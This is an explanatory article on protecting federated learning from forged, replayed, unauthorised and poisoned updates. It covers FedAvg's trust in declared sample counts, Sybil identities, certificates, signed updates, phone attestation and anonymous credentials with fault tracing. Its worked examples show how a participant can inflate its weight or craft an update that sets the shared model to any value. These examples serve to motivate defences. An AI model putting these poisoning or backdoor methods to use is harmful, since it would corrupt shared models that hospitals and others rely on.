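# Keeping malicious and unauthorised updates out of federated learning: identity checks, permissions and validation before aggregation

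## How can one participant's update harm a shared model?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, whereas developers usually gather all the data in one place first. A model's parameters are a long list of numbers, which training adjusts until the model's predictions fit the data. Each participant, such as a hospital, company or phone, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameters, or the change in them, to a server. The server combines these updates into a new shared model.

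McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning and introduced its standard rule for combining updates in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) report in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that Google was by then using it for its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple for its QuickType keyboard, and that researchers had proposed it for health records, drug discovery and finance.

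Federated learning protects privacy by never showing the server the training data, so the server has no direct way to tell whether an update came from honest training on real records.

### One round of training

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) simulates ten hospitals that jointly train a small model, with 4,225 parameters, to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. At the start of each round, the server chooses which hospitals take part (here, all ten) and sends them the current parameters. Each hospital makes three training passes over its own records, then sends back its slightly different parameters and declares how many records it trained on. The server merges the ten sets of parameters into one, which becomes the shared model for the next round. Most of the experiments ran for 50 rounds.

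The merging rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging, and Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still describe it as the most widely used. It is a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the list of parameters that participant $k$ sends in the round, $n_k$ is the number of samples it declares, and $n$ is the total that all participants in the round declare. The server applies the formula to each parameter separately. A participant that declares twice as many samples gets twice the weight, which is sensible as long as everybody reports honestly.

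The formula does not use the sender's identity. McMahan and colleagues considered this a privacy advantage because participants could send updates without identifying information over an anonymising network such as Tor. Their work focused on reducing communication, and they left participants that send corrupted updates out of its scope.

### Two numbers the server takes on faith

Suppose ten participants hold 1,000 samples each, so each has a weight of one tenth. Without adding any data, the tenth participant can change one field of its message to claim 9,000 samples. The total then rises to 18,000 and its weight to one half, as much as the other nine together. If the nine send 0.2 for some parameter and the tenth sends 1.0, the shared value is 0.6 instead of the 0.28 that the correct weights would give.

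The server cannot easily detect a false sample count, because checking it would mean looking at the participant's data. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) treats false reporting as an attack in its own right, and notes that it also works for a participant with hardly any data that claims an ordinary amount. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of false counts in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*. They drew ten participants per round from a hundred and had one claim three times its real data volume. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the accuracy of the FedAvg model fell by 2.58 per cent. That participant did not tamper with its training, and the loss came from giving one unrepresentative data set too much weight. The result therefore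 gives little indication of how much damage a participant could do if it also intended harm.

A participant can also manipulate the update itself. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by a weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, one participant can make the result any value it chooses. The attacker takes the result it wants, subtracts what the others contribute, and divides the remainder by its own weight. With ten equal participants, nine of which send 0.2, an attacker that wants the average to be 5 sends 48.2, because (9 × 0.2 + 48.2) / 10 = 5. An attacker with a smaller weight can still do this by sending a larger number.

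The proof assumes that the attacker knows all the other updates, which a real attacker seldom will but may not need to. Late in training, the honest changes roughly cancel out, as *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains, so an attacker can come close to the proof's result by assuming that the other updates leave the model unchanged.

A value of 48.2 stands out among nine values of 0.2, and a simple limit on the size of updates would stop it. A false sample count is harder to stop with a size limit, because the update looks ordinary when it arrives and the server then multiplies it by the false count.

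### Many names, one attacker

A server could ignore the declared counts and weight every participant equally. That removes the incentive to lie about data, but an attacker can then gain influence by registering more identities, which may be easy to create. An attacker who registers five false hospitals beside ten real ones controls 5 of 15 participants, or 33 per cent. Ten false hospitals make 50 per cent and fifteen make 60 per cent. Tertulino and colleagues used these proportions in their experiments, and had each false hospital declare the average honest sample size so that the false hospitals' share of the weight matched their share of participants. If the server does weight by declared counts, an attacker can combine false identities with inflated counts, and five false hospitals that each declare double the average hold half the total weight.

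Many robust aggregation methods, which combine updates in ways that limit the influence of outliers, assume that more than half of the participants are honest.

Researchers call such false participants Sybil identities. The term goes back to Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which examined the problem in peer-to-peer networks. Those networks keep copies of a file on several machines so that no single bad machine can destroy it, but this protection fails if the copies are all on one machine using several names. Douceur asked whether members could tell real machines from invented ones without an authority to vouch for them.

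Douceur argued that, in practice, a network without a trusted authority cannot ensure that each identity belongs to a different participant. The network could require computing work for each identity, for instance by setting every newcomer a puzzle. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest legitimate machine, so an attacker with fifty times that machine's resources can present fifty identities. If the network tests newcomers at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each test and create any number of identities. The network could instead let accepted members vouch for new ones, but this fails once the attacker controls as many accepted identities as the rule demands vouchers, since those can then vouch for any number of others. Douceur describes the proofs as nearly trivial, but the negative result is stronger because his model favours the defender, with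 every message arriving and nobody able to flood the network. The result does not rule out relying on a trusted authority, which may be implicit, as when a network identifies machines by internet addresses and so depends on the body that allocates them.

For hospitals the authority already exists, since public bodies license them. For phones it is much less clear who could play the part.

### Overall damage and backdoors

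Poisoning means sending an update that damages the shared model or plants chosen behaviour in it. Avent and colleagues divide poisoning attacks by their aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, while the model otherwise works well. Their example is an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. The attacker may make the error depend on a small visual mark, which anyone can add to a picture later, or may make the model mislabel every green car.

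General damage and backdoors have to be detected in different ways. Testing the model on ordinary examples can reveal general damage, provided the measure is suitable. In Tertulino and colleagues' hospital data, only 2.16 per cent of admissions end in death, so a useless model that predicts survival for everybody would be right almost 98 per cent of the time. They therefore report AUC, which measures how well the model ranks the patients who died above those who survived, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A backdoor can leave such a score almost unchanged, because hardly any test examples trigger it.

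Attackers do not need many participants. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe an experiment by Fung and colleagues in which two Sybil identities made a digit-reading model misread 96.2 per cent of handwritten 1s as 7s. The case also shows that there is no sharp line between reducing a model's overall accuracy and causing a specific error, which Avent and colleagues describe as a continuum. Because 1s are roughly a tenth of the examples in a set of ten digits, an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the damage, but it would probably not reveal a similar failure on green cars in a set of general photographs.

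### Ten hospitals or ten million phones

How much one bad participant matters depends on the kind of federation. Avent and colleagues distinguish between cross-silo and cross-device federations. A cross-silo federation links institutions, typically between 2 and 100 of them. The server can identify each one, and most take part in every round. A cross-device federation draws on a population of up to ten billion phones or other devices, from which the server selects between 50 and 5,000 per round. The server typically keeps no identifier for a device, and most devices help train a given model at most once. Five per cent or more of the selected devices may drop out of a round because of a low battery or a failed connection, so the server can infer very little from a device's failure to respond.

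If 1,000 of ten million phones are selected in each of 1,000 rounds, a given phone has about a one in ten chance of ever being picked, and it carries about a thousandth of the weight in a round it joins. One of ten equally weighted hospitals carries a tenth of the weight in every round and can adjust its attack as it watches the model develop. This is why Avent and colleagues consider that an adversary controlling one participant may be insignificant among devices but could have an enormous effect among institutions. The comparison assumes that update sizes are limited. Without a limit, Blanchard's algebra also applies to a weight of one thousandth, and a single selection may be enough to harm the model.

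Sybil attacks are also harder when a federation has many participants. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) considers a federation of 1,000 honest participants, where an attacker must add 53 fakes to make up 5 per cent of the total and 429 to make up 30 per cent. Reaching 5 per cent would take more than half a million fakes in a federation of ten million phones, whereas a single fake added to ten hospitals would make up 9 per cent.

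In both kinds of federation, the data is non-IID, meaning that its make-up differs from one participant to the next. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list three ways it can differ. Participants may see different outcomes, like hospitals that specialise in different diseases. They may see different inputs, like phones that photograph cities and phones that photograph countryside. Or they may hold very different amounts of data. Tertulino and colleagues simulated a federation of hospitals by dividing one research database with a random draw that skews the outcomes. The smallest hospital has 8,653 admissions and the largest 105,576, and mortality ranges from 0.11 to 10.5 per cent. These figures illustrate uneven data but don't measure how much real hospitals differ.

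Uneven data make a shared model harder to protect because honest updates differ widely. A hospital where one patient in ten dies will send different parameters from a hospital where one in a thousand dies. A server that rejects unusual updates will reject some honest participants, often those whose data would improve the model most. The variation also lets an attacker choose from a wide range of values that look ordinary.

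### Bad submissions and the people behind them

Five things can be wrong with a submission.

- A forged submission carries the name of a participant that did not send it.
- One altered in transit started out as a genuine update, and somebody changed it between the participant and the server.
- A replayed submission is a genuine message that somebody sends again, for example an update from round 3 that turns up in round 40 and pulls the model back towards an old state.
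- An unauthorised submission comes from a sender that is who it claims to be but has no permission to contribute, such as a hospital that has left the consortium.
- A poisoned submission may be in order in all these respects and still do harm through its content.

The categories can overlap, since a forger usually wants to send a harmful update, but they are worth separating because each needs a different check.

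The attackers fall into three groups. An outsider has no standing in the federation and must forge, intercept or replay other people's messages, or else submit without permission and hope that nobody checks. A Sybil operator runs many identities, each of which may have a perfectly good cryptographic key of its own. Whether its submissions count as unauthorised depends on the rules of admission: where anyone may register, every false hospital is a member in good standing. An insider is a participant with valid credentials that sends harmful updates. (A credential is a signed statement by an issuer that binds a key to an identity or attribute.)

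A harmful update from an insider can come from an institution that isn't malicious. *Fake or Compromised?* distinguishes fake participants that an attacker injects from real ones that the attacker has taken over. The server still identifies a hijacked hospital as the same participant. Avent and colleagues point out that an attacker who can only tamper with a participant's training data, for example by swapping labels, can still poison the model, even if the participant follows every instruction correctly.

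A corrupt server is a separate matter. It could change the shared model directly, and no inspection of incoming updates would help.

### What a gate can establish

A gate is a check that an update must pass before the server combines it with other updates. It can test who sent the update, whether they were allowed to send it, whether it is intact and current, and whether it is harmless.

| Question | Catches | Lets through |
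|---|---|---|
| Who sent this? | Forged submissions | Sybil identities that sign with their own keys |
| Were they allowed to? | Unauthorised submissions, including those of Sybil identities that no issuer has approved | Poisoned updates from approved participants |
| Is it intact and current? | Submissions altered in transit or replayed | Harmful updates that arrive unchanged and on time |
| Is it harmless? | Poisoned updates whose harm shows in their numbers or in a test | Harm that resembles honest variation, and backdoors that no test example sets off |

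Authentication establishes who sent an update, and authorisation establishes whether they were allowed to. A gate that judges updates only by their sender is an identity gate. Such a gate and the check that a message is intact and current both rely on keys, signatures and records, and can give definite answers. Tertulino and colleagues prove that their gate excludes every sender without a valid credential, provided that the issuer is honest, the cryptography is secure, the record of admitted updates is reliable and the server follows the protocol. They add that the proof does not cover the quality of the updates that get in.

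A valid signature proves that a hospital declared 9,000 samples, but the hospital may have only 1,000. A freshness check tests only whether the message is new, so an insider can take a model from round 3, sign it again in round 40 and pass. When the sender has valid credentials, false counts and stale models have to be caught by checking whether the update would harm the shared model.

To judge whether an update is harmful, the server needs an update check, which tests the update's content, form or effect on the model. This gives it statistical evidence at best. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, the server cannot examine them individually. Even when it can, it must still decide whether unusual parameters came from a hospital with unusual patients or from one that reversed its labels.

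## How does the server establish which institution sent an update?

An update reaches the server as a file of numbers labelled with a hospital's name, but anyone who can connect to the server could supply that name. Public-key cryptography provides stronger evidence of the sender's identity. Each hospital generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it shares. It uses the private key to compute a signature for each update, and the server uses the public key to check that signature. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature. The server must still establish which hospital the public key belongs to, which requires paperwork as well as mathematics.

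### From enrolment to a certificate

Suppose a hospital applies to join a consortium. An issuer, which might be the consortium's own office or a health regulator, first vets the application by checking that the hospital exists and holds a licence, and that the person applying may act on its behalf. The issuer is the trusted authority required by Douceur's argument. Vetting is the only step that stops Sybil identities, because the later steps check keys, and an attacker can generate a thousand key pairs in moments.

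The hospital then generates its key pair on its own machine and sends the issuer the public key, with a signature proving that it holds the private one. A key pair does not stop bad submissions by itself, but it matters who generates it. If the organisers generate and hand out everyone's keys, which is convenient in a small pilot, they could sign updates in any hospital's name.

The issuer makes a certificate, a short file that contains the hospital's name, its public key, a serial number and an end date, and signs it with the issuer's private key. The server needs only the issuer's public key to check every member's certificate. These checks stop a forger who generates a new key pair and claims that it belongs to the hospital, because no certificate from the issuer links that key to the hospital's name. Certificates are public, so the forger can copy the hospital's real one, but can't use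 it without the matching private key.

### The connection

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects most web traffic, usually with only the server presenting a certificate. In mutual TLS, the hospital presents one too. When the two connect, each contributes fresh random values, and together they derive temporary session keys. The hospital signs a record of this exchange with its private key. The server uses the public key in the hospital's certificate to check the signature, and the issuer's public key to check the certificate. From then on, both sides encrypt what they send and attach a short code, computed with the session keys, that lets the receiver detect any change.

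An outsider without a certificate therefore cannot submit anything, and someone on the network between the hospital and the server cannot alter an update unnoticed. An eavesdropper also cannot record a session and replay it later, because the new session will have different keys. By checking the server's certificate, the hospital avoids sending its updates to an impostor or training on a model supplied by one.

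Mutual TLS assures the server during the connection that the data came from the hospital, but it leaves no proof that the server could later show anyone else. The hospital's signature covers only the details of the connection, and both sides hold the same session keys, so the server could have forged any message from the hospital. Suppose the shared model gets much worse in round 12 and the server's operator blames one hospital, citing the log. If the hospital says the log is wrong, an auditor has no way to tell who is right.

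In many installations, the TLS connection ends at a gateway in front of the server, so TLS no longer protects the update as it passes through queues and storage.

### Signing the update itself

Both problems go away if the hospital signs each update. A suitable signature is

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(u),\ n,\ \text{hospital},\ \text{study},\ t,\ r\big)$$

where $sk$ is the hospital's private key, $u$ the update, $n$ the declared number of samples, $t$ the round number and $r$ a nonce, meaning a random number that the hospital uses only once. $H$ is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces the 17 kilobytes or so of Tertulino and colleagues' hospital model to 32 bytes, and it would do the same to a model a million times larger.

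The hash exposes any change made to the update between the hospital and the code that combines the updates, including a change in the server's own storage. The round number stops replays from earlier rounds, because a resubmitted update still contains its old number. If a hospital takes part in two studies that train models of the same shape, the study name stops an attacker from moving an update from one to the other. The nonce lets the server detect a second copy within the same round, which would otherwise double the hospital's weight. The signature must also cover the sample count, or somebody could inflate the count without changing the parameters.

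To verify a submission, the server looks up the hospital's certificate, checks the signature, recomputes the hash from the file it received, and compares the study, round and nonce with its own records. If it stores the signed message and the certificate, an auditor can repeat the cryptographic checks years later without trusting the server, because the server could not have produced the signature. But the server can still discard an update and claim it never arrived, unless it has given the hospital a signed receipt.

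### Expiry, revocation and stolen keys

Every certificate has an expiry date, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. Shorter lifetimes give better protection but create more work, because someone at each hospital has to renew the certificate more often. If an honest hospital misses a renewal, the server will reject its updates too.

If a hospital leaves the consortium or reports a theft, the issuer has to revoke its certificate, which means cancelling it before it expires. The issuer cannot recall the copies already in circulation, so it publishes a list of cancelled serial numbers or answers queries about individual certificates. Revocation works only if the server checks whether a certificate has been cancelled. The operators also have to decide what the server does when it cannot reach the list. Refusing everybody halts the training, but accepting everybody gives a thief a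 reason to block the server's access to the list. A connection that the hospital opened before the revocation may also stay open, so if training lasts for weeks, the server should check certificates at every round.

Someone who steals a hospital's private key can pass every check described so far until the issuer revokes the certificate. Two different updates for the same round, both validly signed with the hospital's key, may be a sign of theft, but the thief can avoid this conflict by submitting only in rounds the hospital sits out. Hospitals can make the key hard to copy by keeping it in a hardware module that signs messages without releasing the key, although an intruder in the hospital's systems may still be able to make the module sign a harmful update.

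Revocation does not remove updates that the server has already combined. The signed records show the operators which rounds contain the hospital's submissions and how far back they might have to go for a clean model. Theft also weakens the records as proof, because the hospital can say that the thief signed the update in round 12, and the signature cannot show who was using the key at the time.

### Identifiers that a hospital creates itself

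A certificate puts the hospital's name, its key and the issuer's approval into one document, whereas decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials separate them. A decentralised identifier is a globally unique name that a hospital creates for itself and links to a key pair it controls. A verifiable credential is a digital statement about the identifier's holder, signed by an issuer. For example, a regulator might sign a statement that the holder is a licensed hospital. The hospital stores its credentials in a digital wallet and presents them to the server. The server checks the issuer's signature and has the hospital sign a fresh challenge with the linked key, because a thief could otherwise present a copied credential.

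This arrangement suits a hospital that needs approval from several bodies, because it can collect all their statements under one identifier. It still needs an issuer, because anybody can create any number of decentralised identifiers, and the server can't rely on them until a trusted party has vouched for them. Acheme and Edegbe (2026), in *A Decentralized Identity Framework for Secure Federated Learning in Healthcare*, present their system as independent of centralised authorities, but a single "Regulator agent" issues its credentials. Their design does avoid a shared ledger, as the credentials pass directly between the parties.

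They tested it on simulated hospitals, some honest and some malicious, that trained a cancer classifier. Without the framework, a severe poisoning attack reduced accuracy to 0.68, and the model detected only 51 per cent of malignant cases. With it, accuracy was 0.95 and the model detected 99 per cent. The identity checks added 75.5 milliseconds per round, which hardly matters in training that takes minutes or hours. A credential check can exclude only attackers without a credential from the regulator, so the result shows how much damage these outsiders would do if the server let them in, but not how much a malicious hospital with the regulator's approval would do.

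### What Flower and NVIDIA FLARE provide

A consortium can use existing software for part of this. Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, has a server component called the SuperLink, to which each participant connects through a component called SuperNode. Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes* describes two modes. The automatic mode is on by default and needs no configuration. The SuperLink checks a signature over a timestamp in every request, which is meant to prevent impersonation and replay. The server can therefore verify that two requests came from the holder of the same key, but not that the holder is a hospital. Any SuperNode may connect in this mode, so an attacker could connect with twenty keys.

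The stricter mode admits only SuperNodes whose public keys an operator has registered. The operator must enable it with an option when starting the SuperLink, and it works only over TLS. As in mutual TLS, the SuperNode checks the server's certificate, but it proves its own identity by signing a timestamp instead of presenting a certificate. The operator's list of keys replaces the certificate issuer, which is reasonable for ten hospitals, provided somebody vets each hospital before registering its key.

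In both modes the signature covers a timestamp. The guide describes no signature over the update itself, so a consortium that wants lasting proof of who sent what would have to add one. An operator can permanently unregister a SuperNode at any time, and a hospital that wants to return needs a new key pair. Flower also supplies a script that generates keys for all participants at once, but recommends it only for prototypes and warns that the security of the whole system depends on keeping the credentials safe.

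In NVIDIA FLARE, both the client and the server rely on certificates. In the framework's `nvflare.private.fed.authenticator` module, a client registers with the server using its own certificate, the matching private key, the issuer's root certificate and the server identity it expects. Another parameter records whether the project is in "secure training mode". A project can evidently run without that mode, so operators should confirm the setting before relying on the certificates.

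### Two papers in 89

Research on federated learning in healthcare has mostly omitted authentication. *Recent methodological advances in federated learning for healthcare* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2024) reviews 89 papers, published between January 2015 and February 2023, that proposed new methods for training on health data. Only two included a check that a participant belonged to the approved network before the server accepted its data. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a platform called FLA³, restates this as 87 of 89 papers lacking node authentication.

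Even the two exceptions may not establish which hospital sent an update. Both used ring signatures, which in their usual form prove that some member of a group signed a message without revealing which member. That keeps outsiders out, but it would not help an auditor trace the update from round 12.

The review's finding is good evidence that researchers rarely designed or tested authentication along with their methods, but it does not show that 98 per cent of working hospital federations lack it. The review covers papers on methods, almost all of which reported experiments in controlled environments. If ten simulated hospitals run on one computer, there is nobody to authenticate, and leaving authentication out doesn't make the learning method any worse. The review's other counts are consistent with this explanation. In 83 of the 89 papers the researchers wrote their own federated-learning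 software instead of using an existing framework, and in 70 the participants exchanged their data unencrypted. The review also stops in early 2023 and excludes 131 papers that applied existing methods to health data unchanged. The danger is that somebody moves research code into a hospital without noticing that it lacks authentication, so Zhang and colleagues recommend that servers authenticate and authorise every participant they exchange data with.

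### Testing a gate on submissions it must refuse

A recent design puts most of the checks in this section into one rule. Das, Banerjee and Mohanty (2026), in *iGRAIL*, have each hospital encrypt its update, hash the result, and sign the hash together with the hospital's identifier, the round number and a nonce. The hospital records the verification data on a blockchain, a ledger that many machines maintain jointly, and a program on that ledger keeps the list of authorised hospitals. The server admits an update if

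$$v = a \cdot I \cdot S \cdot F = 1$$

Each factor is either 0 or 1. Authorisation, $a$, is 1 if the hospital is on the list. Integrity, $I$, is 1 if the recomputed hash matches the recorded one, and $S$ is 1 if the signature is valid under the hospital's public key. Freshness, $F$, is 1 if the update has the current round number and a nonce that nobody has used before. If any factor is 0, the product is 0 and the update is rejected.

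The signed message omits the study name and the declared sample count. Leaving out the study name is harmless as long as the hospitals use their keys for a single study, but the paper's formula for combining updates weights each hospital by the sample count it declares. A consortium that adopted the scheme would want the signature to cover both. Because the hospitals sign the encrypted update, anyone settling a dispute later also needs the decryption key.

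The checks take little time. Protecting an update of 4,096 kilobytes took 2.4 milliseconds, and verifying it took 2.5. Over 20 rounds on one of the diabetes data sets, verification took 0.045 seconds out of a total of 37.1, and local training took nearly all of that total. Das and colleagues note that these times exclude the wait for a public blockchain to confirm a transaction.

The paper compares iGRAIL with two baselines: ordinary federated learning, and a version that has blockchain verification but lacks iGRAIL's synthetic patient records and privacy noise. The main experiments used three hospitals, 20 rounds and four health data sets, with between 569 and 100,000 records each. In the attack experiment, training ran normally for five rounds, then one of the hospitals sent malicious updates until the end. Ordinary federated learning deteriorated sharply on all six measures, including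 accuracy, the share of positive cases found and AUC. Both systems with verification stayed fairly steady. The version without synthetic records and noise did better than iGRAIL on several measures, so the protection comes from the verification that both systems share. The paper shows these results as curves and doesn't tabulate the losses.

The three systems faced different attacks. Ordinary federated learning received a perturbed model update and averaged it in. The other two received protected submissions that the experimenters had tampered with, and the integrity check detects tampering. Das and colleagues describe the injected updates as invalid and state that the verification mechanisms reject them, so the experiment's design guaranteed that these submissions would be refused. One of the three hospitals was shut out from round 6, so the steady curves show that the other two could keep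 training a usable model. The systems also combined updates differently, as the paper lists FedAvg for ordinary federated learning and a "trust-weighted" rule for the other two.

The clearest evidence for the gate comes from a separate test, in which it accepted a valid update and refused a tampered one, a replayed one and one from an unauthorised sender. The test covered only four cases and shows only that the software follows its rule, but Das and colleagues built the gate to make these decisions.

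The paper's main gains come from experiments without attacks and are unrelated to identity. On the first diabetes data set, iGRAIL reached an accuracy of 96.3 per cent, compared with 91.2 per cent for the blockchain baseline, but it detected only 63 per cent of the patients with diabetes, compared with the baseline's 90 per cent. Accuracy is a poor measure here, as it was for hospital deaths, because only 8.5 per cent of the records are positive.

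Das and colleagues write that a legitimate participant can create a poisoned update that still satisfies all of the gate's cryptographic requirements. If the attacking hospital had signed its perturbed parameters with its own key, for the right round and with a new nonce, all four factors would have been 1 and the server would have combined the update with the rest. Das and colleagues say that stopping such an update would require checks on the model itself or robust aggregation, but they tested neither.

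## What can be established about phones and anonymous participants?

The identity checks described so far start from a list of vetted institutions. A consortium office can telephone ten hospitals and inspect their licences, but nobody can do the same for the owners of ten million phones. They have no licence to inspect, and collecting their passport details would give the operator a register of names it doesn't otherwise need.

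Some participants also have good reason to stay anonymous. Secure aggregation hides the contents of an update but not who took part, and *AnoFel* (2023), a design for anonymous federated learning, notes that taking part can itself be sensitive. For example, if a study trains a model on the phones of people who take HIV medication, its list of participants reveals who takes it.

For phones and anonymous participants, the server has to rely on weaker evidence than a name. It can check that an update comes from a genuine phone running the right app, or that the sender is an approved member, without learning which one.

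### What a phone can prove

Google faced this problem when it trained models across tens of millions of Android phones, inviting a few hundred into a typical round. In *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019) explain that they wanted phones to take part anonymously, which ruled out checking the user's identity. They relied instead on Android's remote attestation, in which a device supplies signed evidence about its hardware and software. On Android phones with a hardware-backed keystore, attestation can work as follows.

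1. The server sends the app a random challenge, so that nobody can pass off old evidence as new.
2. The app asks the keystore, a protected store for cryptographic keys, to generate a new key pair.
3. The keystore creates a certificate for the new public key and signs it with an attestation key. The certificate contains the challenge, the app's identity, the phone's security patch level and the result of a check that the phone made when it started up.
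4. The server follows the chain of certificates up to a root that it trusts, looks for revoked certificates, and compares the other fields with its own rules.
5. The app can then sign its update with the new key, which ties the update to the evidence.

The start-up check is called verified boot. According to attestation.app, a service that audits Android devices, the phone validates its firmware and its whole operating system from a root of trust in the hardware, and passes the result to the keystore. The operating system supplies the app's identity, so the server can rely on that field only if the operating system is genuine.

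According to A-SIT Plus' *Data Protection and Privacy in Mobile Attestation*, the server receives the certificates and the fields in them, but Google does not observe individual checks because the server periodically downloads Google's revocation lists. The operator can require recent patches or accept older phones. A strict rule also excludes honest people with old phones, which keeps their data out of the model's training.

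None of these fields describes the training data. In Google's 2019 design, each app keeps a store of examples, such as the suggestions it showed and whether the user accepted them, and the training software uses whatever is there. Somebody who wants a keyboard to suggest a brand name could type that name thousands of times on an ordinary phone. The phone, operating system and app would all be genuine and the software would train correctly, but the update would be poisoned. Bonawitz and colleagues claimed only "some protection" against compromised devices, and their paper's scope excluded content farms that use uncompromised phones. The boot check may also miss malicious software that gets in after start-up.

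### Servers that prove themselves to phones

Google's more recent publications describe attestation in the opposite direction, with phones checking the server. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which phones encrypt their updates and the server can process them only inside a trusted execution environment. This protected part of a processor is designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter what runs there. The phone receives signed evidence from the hardware showing which code will handle its update.

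Eichner and colleagues are concerned with a Sybil attack by the operator, who invents users with known values, adds one real user, and subtracts the invented values from the sum to learn the real user's value. The system defends against this by limiting the size of each contribution and adding noise to the result. A size limit also reduces a poisoner's influence, but the paper's aim is to protect the phone's owner.

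Google's *On-Device Personalization Federated Compute Server* documented a related service for Android in February 2025. In one of the 13 steps of its training flow, the software that combines the updates must attest itself before it receives the decryption keys, but the phone does not attest itself in any step. Google may have checked phones elsewhere in the software, so the documentation does not establish whether the server admitted any device or kept false ones out.

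Attestation evidence can contain enough detail to help a server tell one phone from another, which is a problem if participants are meant to be anonymous. To check phones without recognising them, Apple researchers Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2023), in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis*, suggest an anonymous method with a rate limit, such as Privacy Pass. One party checks the phone, and an issuer signs a token without seeing its contents. The phone later uncovers the token and presents it to the server, which can verify the signature but cannot connect the token to the phone that requested it. The party that checks phones can limit how many tokens each one obtains. The phone also has to send its update through an anonymising service, since its network address could otherwise identify it.

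### What one more identity costs an attacker

Attestation does not stop an attacker from buying more phones, but it helps to the extent that it makes each extra identity expensive. A federation could use deposits, invitations or rate limits for the same purpose.

| Method | Cost of one more identity | How an attacker can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Another genuine phone | Use phones it already owns for other frauds, or extract one attestation key and imitate many phones until somebody revokes it |
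| Refundable deposit | Interest on the money while the operator holds it | Avoid any fault that the operator can prove |
| Invitation | Winning over or bribing an existing member | Let its accepted identities invite the next ones |
| Rate limit alone | Nothing | Register more identities |

If second-hand phones cost $50 each, an attacker would have to spend about $26 million on roughly 526,000 phones to gain a 5 per cent share of a federation with ten million honest phones. A refundable deposit of $50 per identity would require the same sum up front, but at 5 per cent annual interest the attacker would lose only about $110,000 if the money were held for a month. Neither would protect a federation of ten participants that anyone could join, because a single $50 identity would give the attacker more than 5 per cent.

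The first invitation can be hard for an attacker to get, but once admitted, the attacker can easily invite fake participants, which is the weakness Douceur found in vouching. A cap on invitations per member slows this down, provided new members must wait before inviting anyone.

A rate limit restricts how often an attacker can use each identity. Google's *Create a federated learning job* includes a sample configuration with a minimum separation of three rounds before the same client takes part again. An attacker that wants to be present in every round then needs about three identities. This hardly matters if the attacker can create identities at will, but if attestation ties each identity to a real phone, the attacker needs about three phones.

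### Linking faults to an unknown member

An anonymous credential lets a participant prove that an issuer has approved it without showing anything the server could recognise next time. The server then can't tell whether ten bad submissions came from ten participants or from one. In *VeilFL*, Mishra, Abidin and Preneel (2026) propose linking a participant's faults to one another first, and revealing its name only after several faults.

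Joining is not anonymous, because the client identifies itself to the issuer. The client chooses a secret number $u$ and computes a directory handle, $J = K^u$, where $K$ is the public key of an identification committee. The calculation uses a mathematical group in which recovering $u$ from $J$ is infeasible. The issuer records $J$ beside the client's name and signs a credential for $u$ without seeing $u$.

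In each round, the client sends three things along with its update:

- a proof that it holds a valid credential, which looks different every time;
- a pseudonym, $N = \hat{g}^u$, where $\hat{g}$ is computed from the details of the round, so that the pseudonym stays the same within a round and changes in the next;
- a tracing handle, $U = g^u$, where $g$ is a fixed public value, encrypted so that only a tracing committee can open it.

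The proof also shows that all three use the same $u$, and it binds them to the update. The client splits the update between two servers, which use the PINE protocol to check that it is not too large. Neither server sees the whole update.

A fault occurs when a client sends two different submissions in one round, which the repeated pseudonym reveals, or when PINE rejects a client's update. Neither an identical resubmission nor an unfinished check counts as a fault. Both servers must sign the fault record before a public log accepts it. When PINE rejects an update, the log can verify the two signatures but can't repeat the check, because it never receives the update. Two colluding servers could therefore invent a rejection, but Mishra and colleagues assume that the servers do not collude.

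Once the log has confirmed a fault, the tracing committee decrypts $U$, which requires a minimum number of members, for example two out of three. The log records this fault and any later ones by the same client under the handle $U$. The issuer's directory does not contain $U$, so nobody can look up the client's name at this point.

When the log holds $q$ separate faults under one handle, the identification committee, which has different members, may apply its secret key $\kappa$. Since its public key is $K = g^\kappa$, the result is the handle in the issuer's directory:

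$$U^\kappa = (g^u)^\kappa = (g^\kappa)^u = K^u = J$$

The issuer then looks up the name. Nobody opens the client's accepted submissions, and they remain unlinkable even after the client has been identified.

Honest committee members, rather than the mathematics, enforce the threshold $q$ by counting the faults before they apply their shares of the key. Enough dishonest members could compute $J$ after a single fault. If the tracing committee were also corrupt, the two committees could open any submission and, with the issuer's directory, name its sender. Mishra and colleagues assume that dishonest members stay below the required number in each committee, so a consortium should not fill both with people who work for the same employer.

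### Why one fault is not enough

Mishra and colleagues would not identify a client after one fault, because an update can exceed the size limit by accident, perhaps through a corrupted record or a wrong training setting. A client that crashes after sending its update, trains again and sends a slightly different one would also commit a fault. Revealing a client's name to the consortium cannot be undone, whereas waiting for more evidence does not let the faulty update into the model, because the servers have already excluded it.

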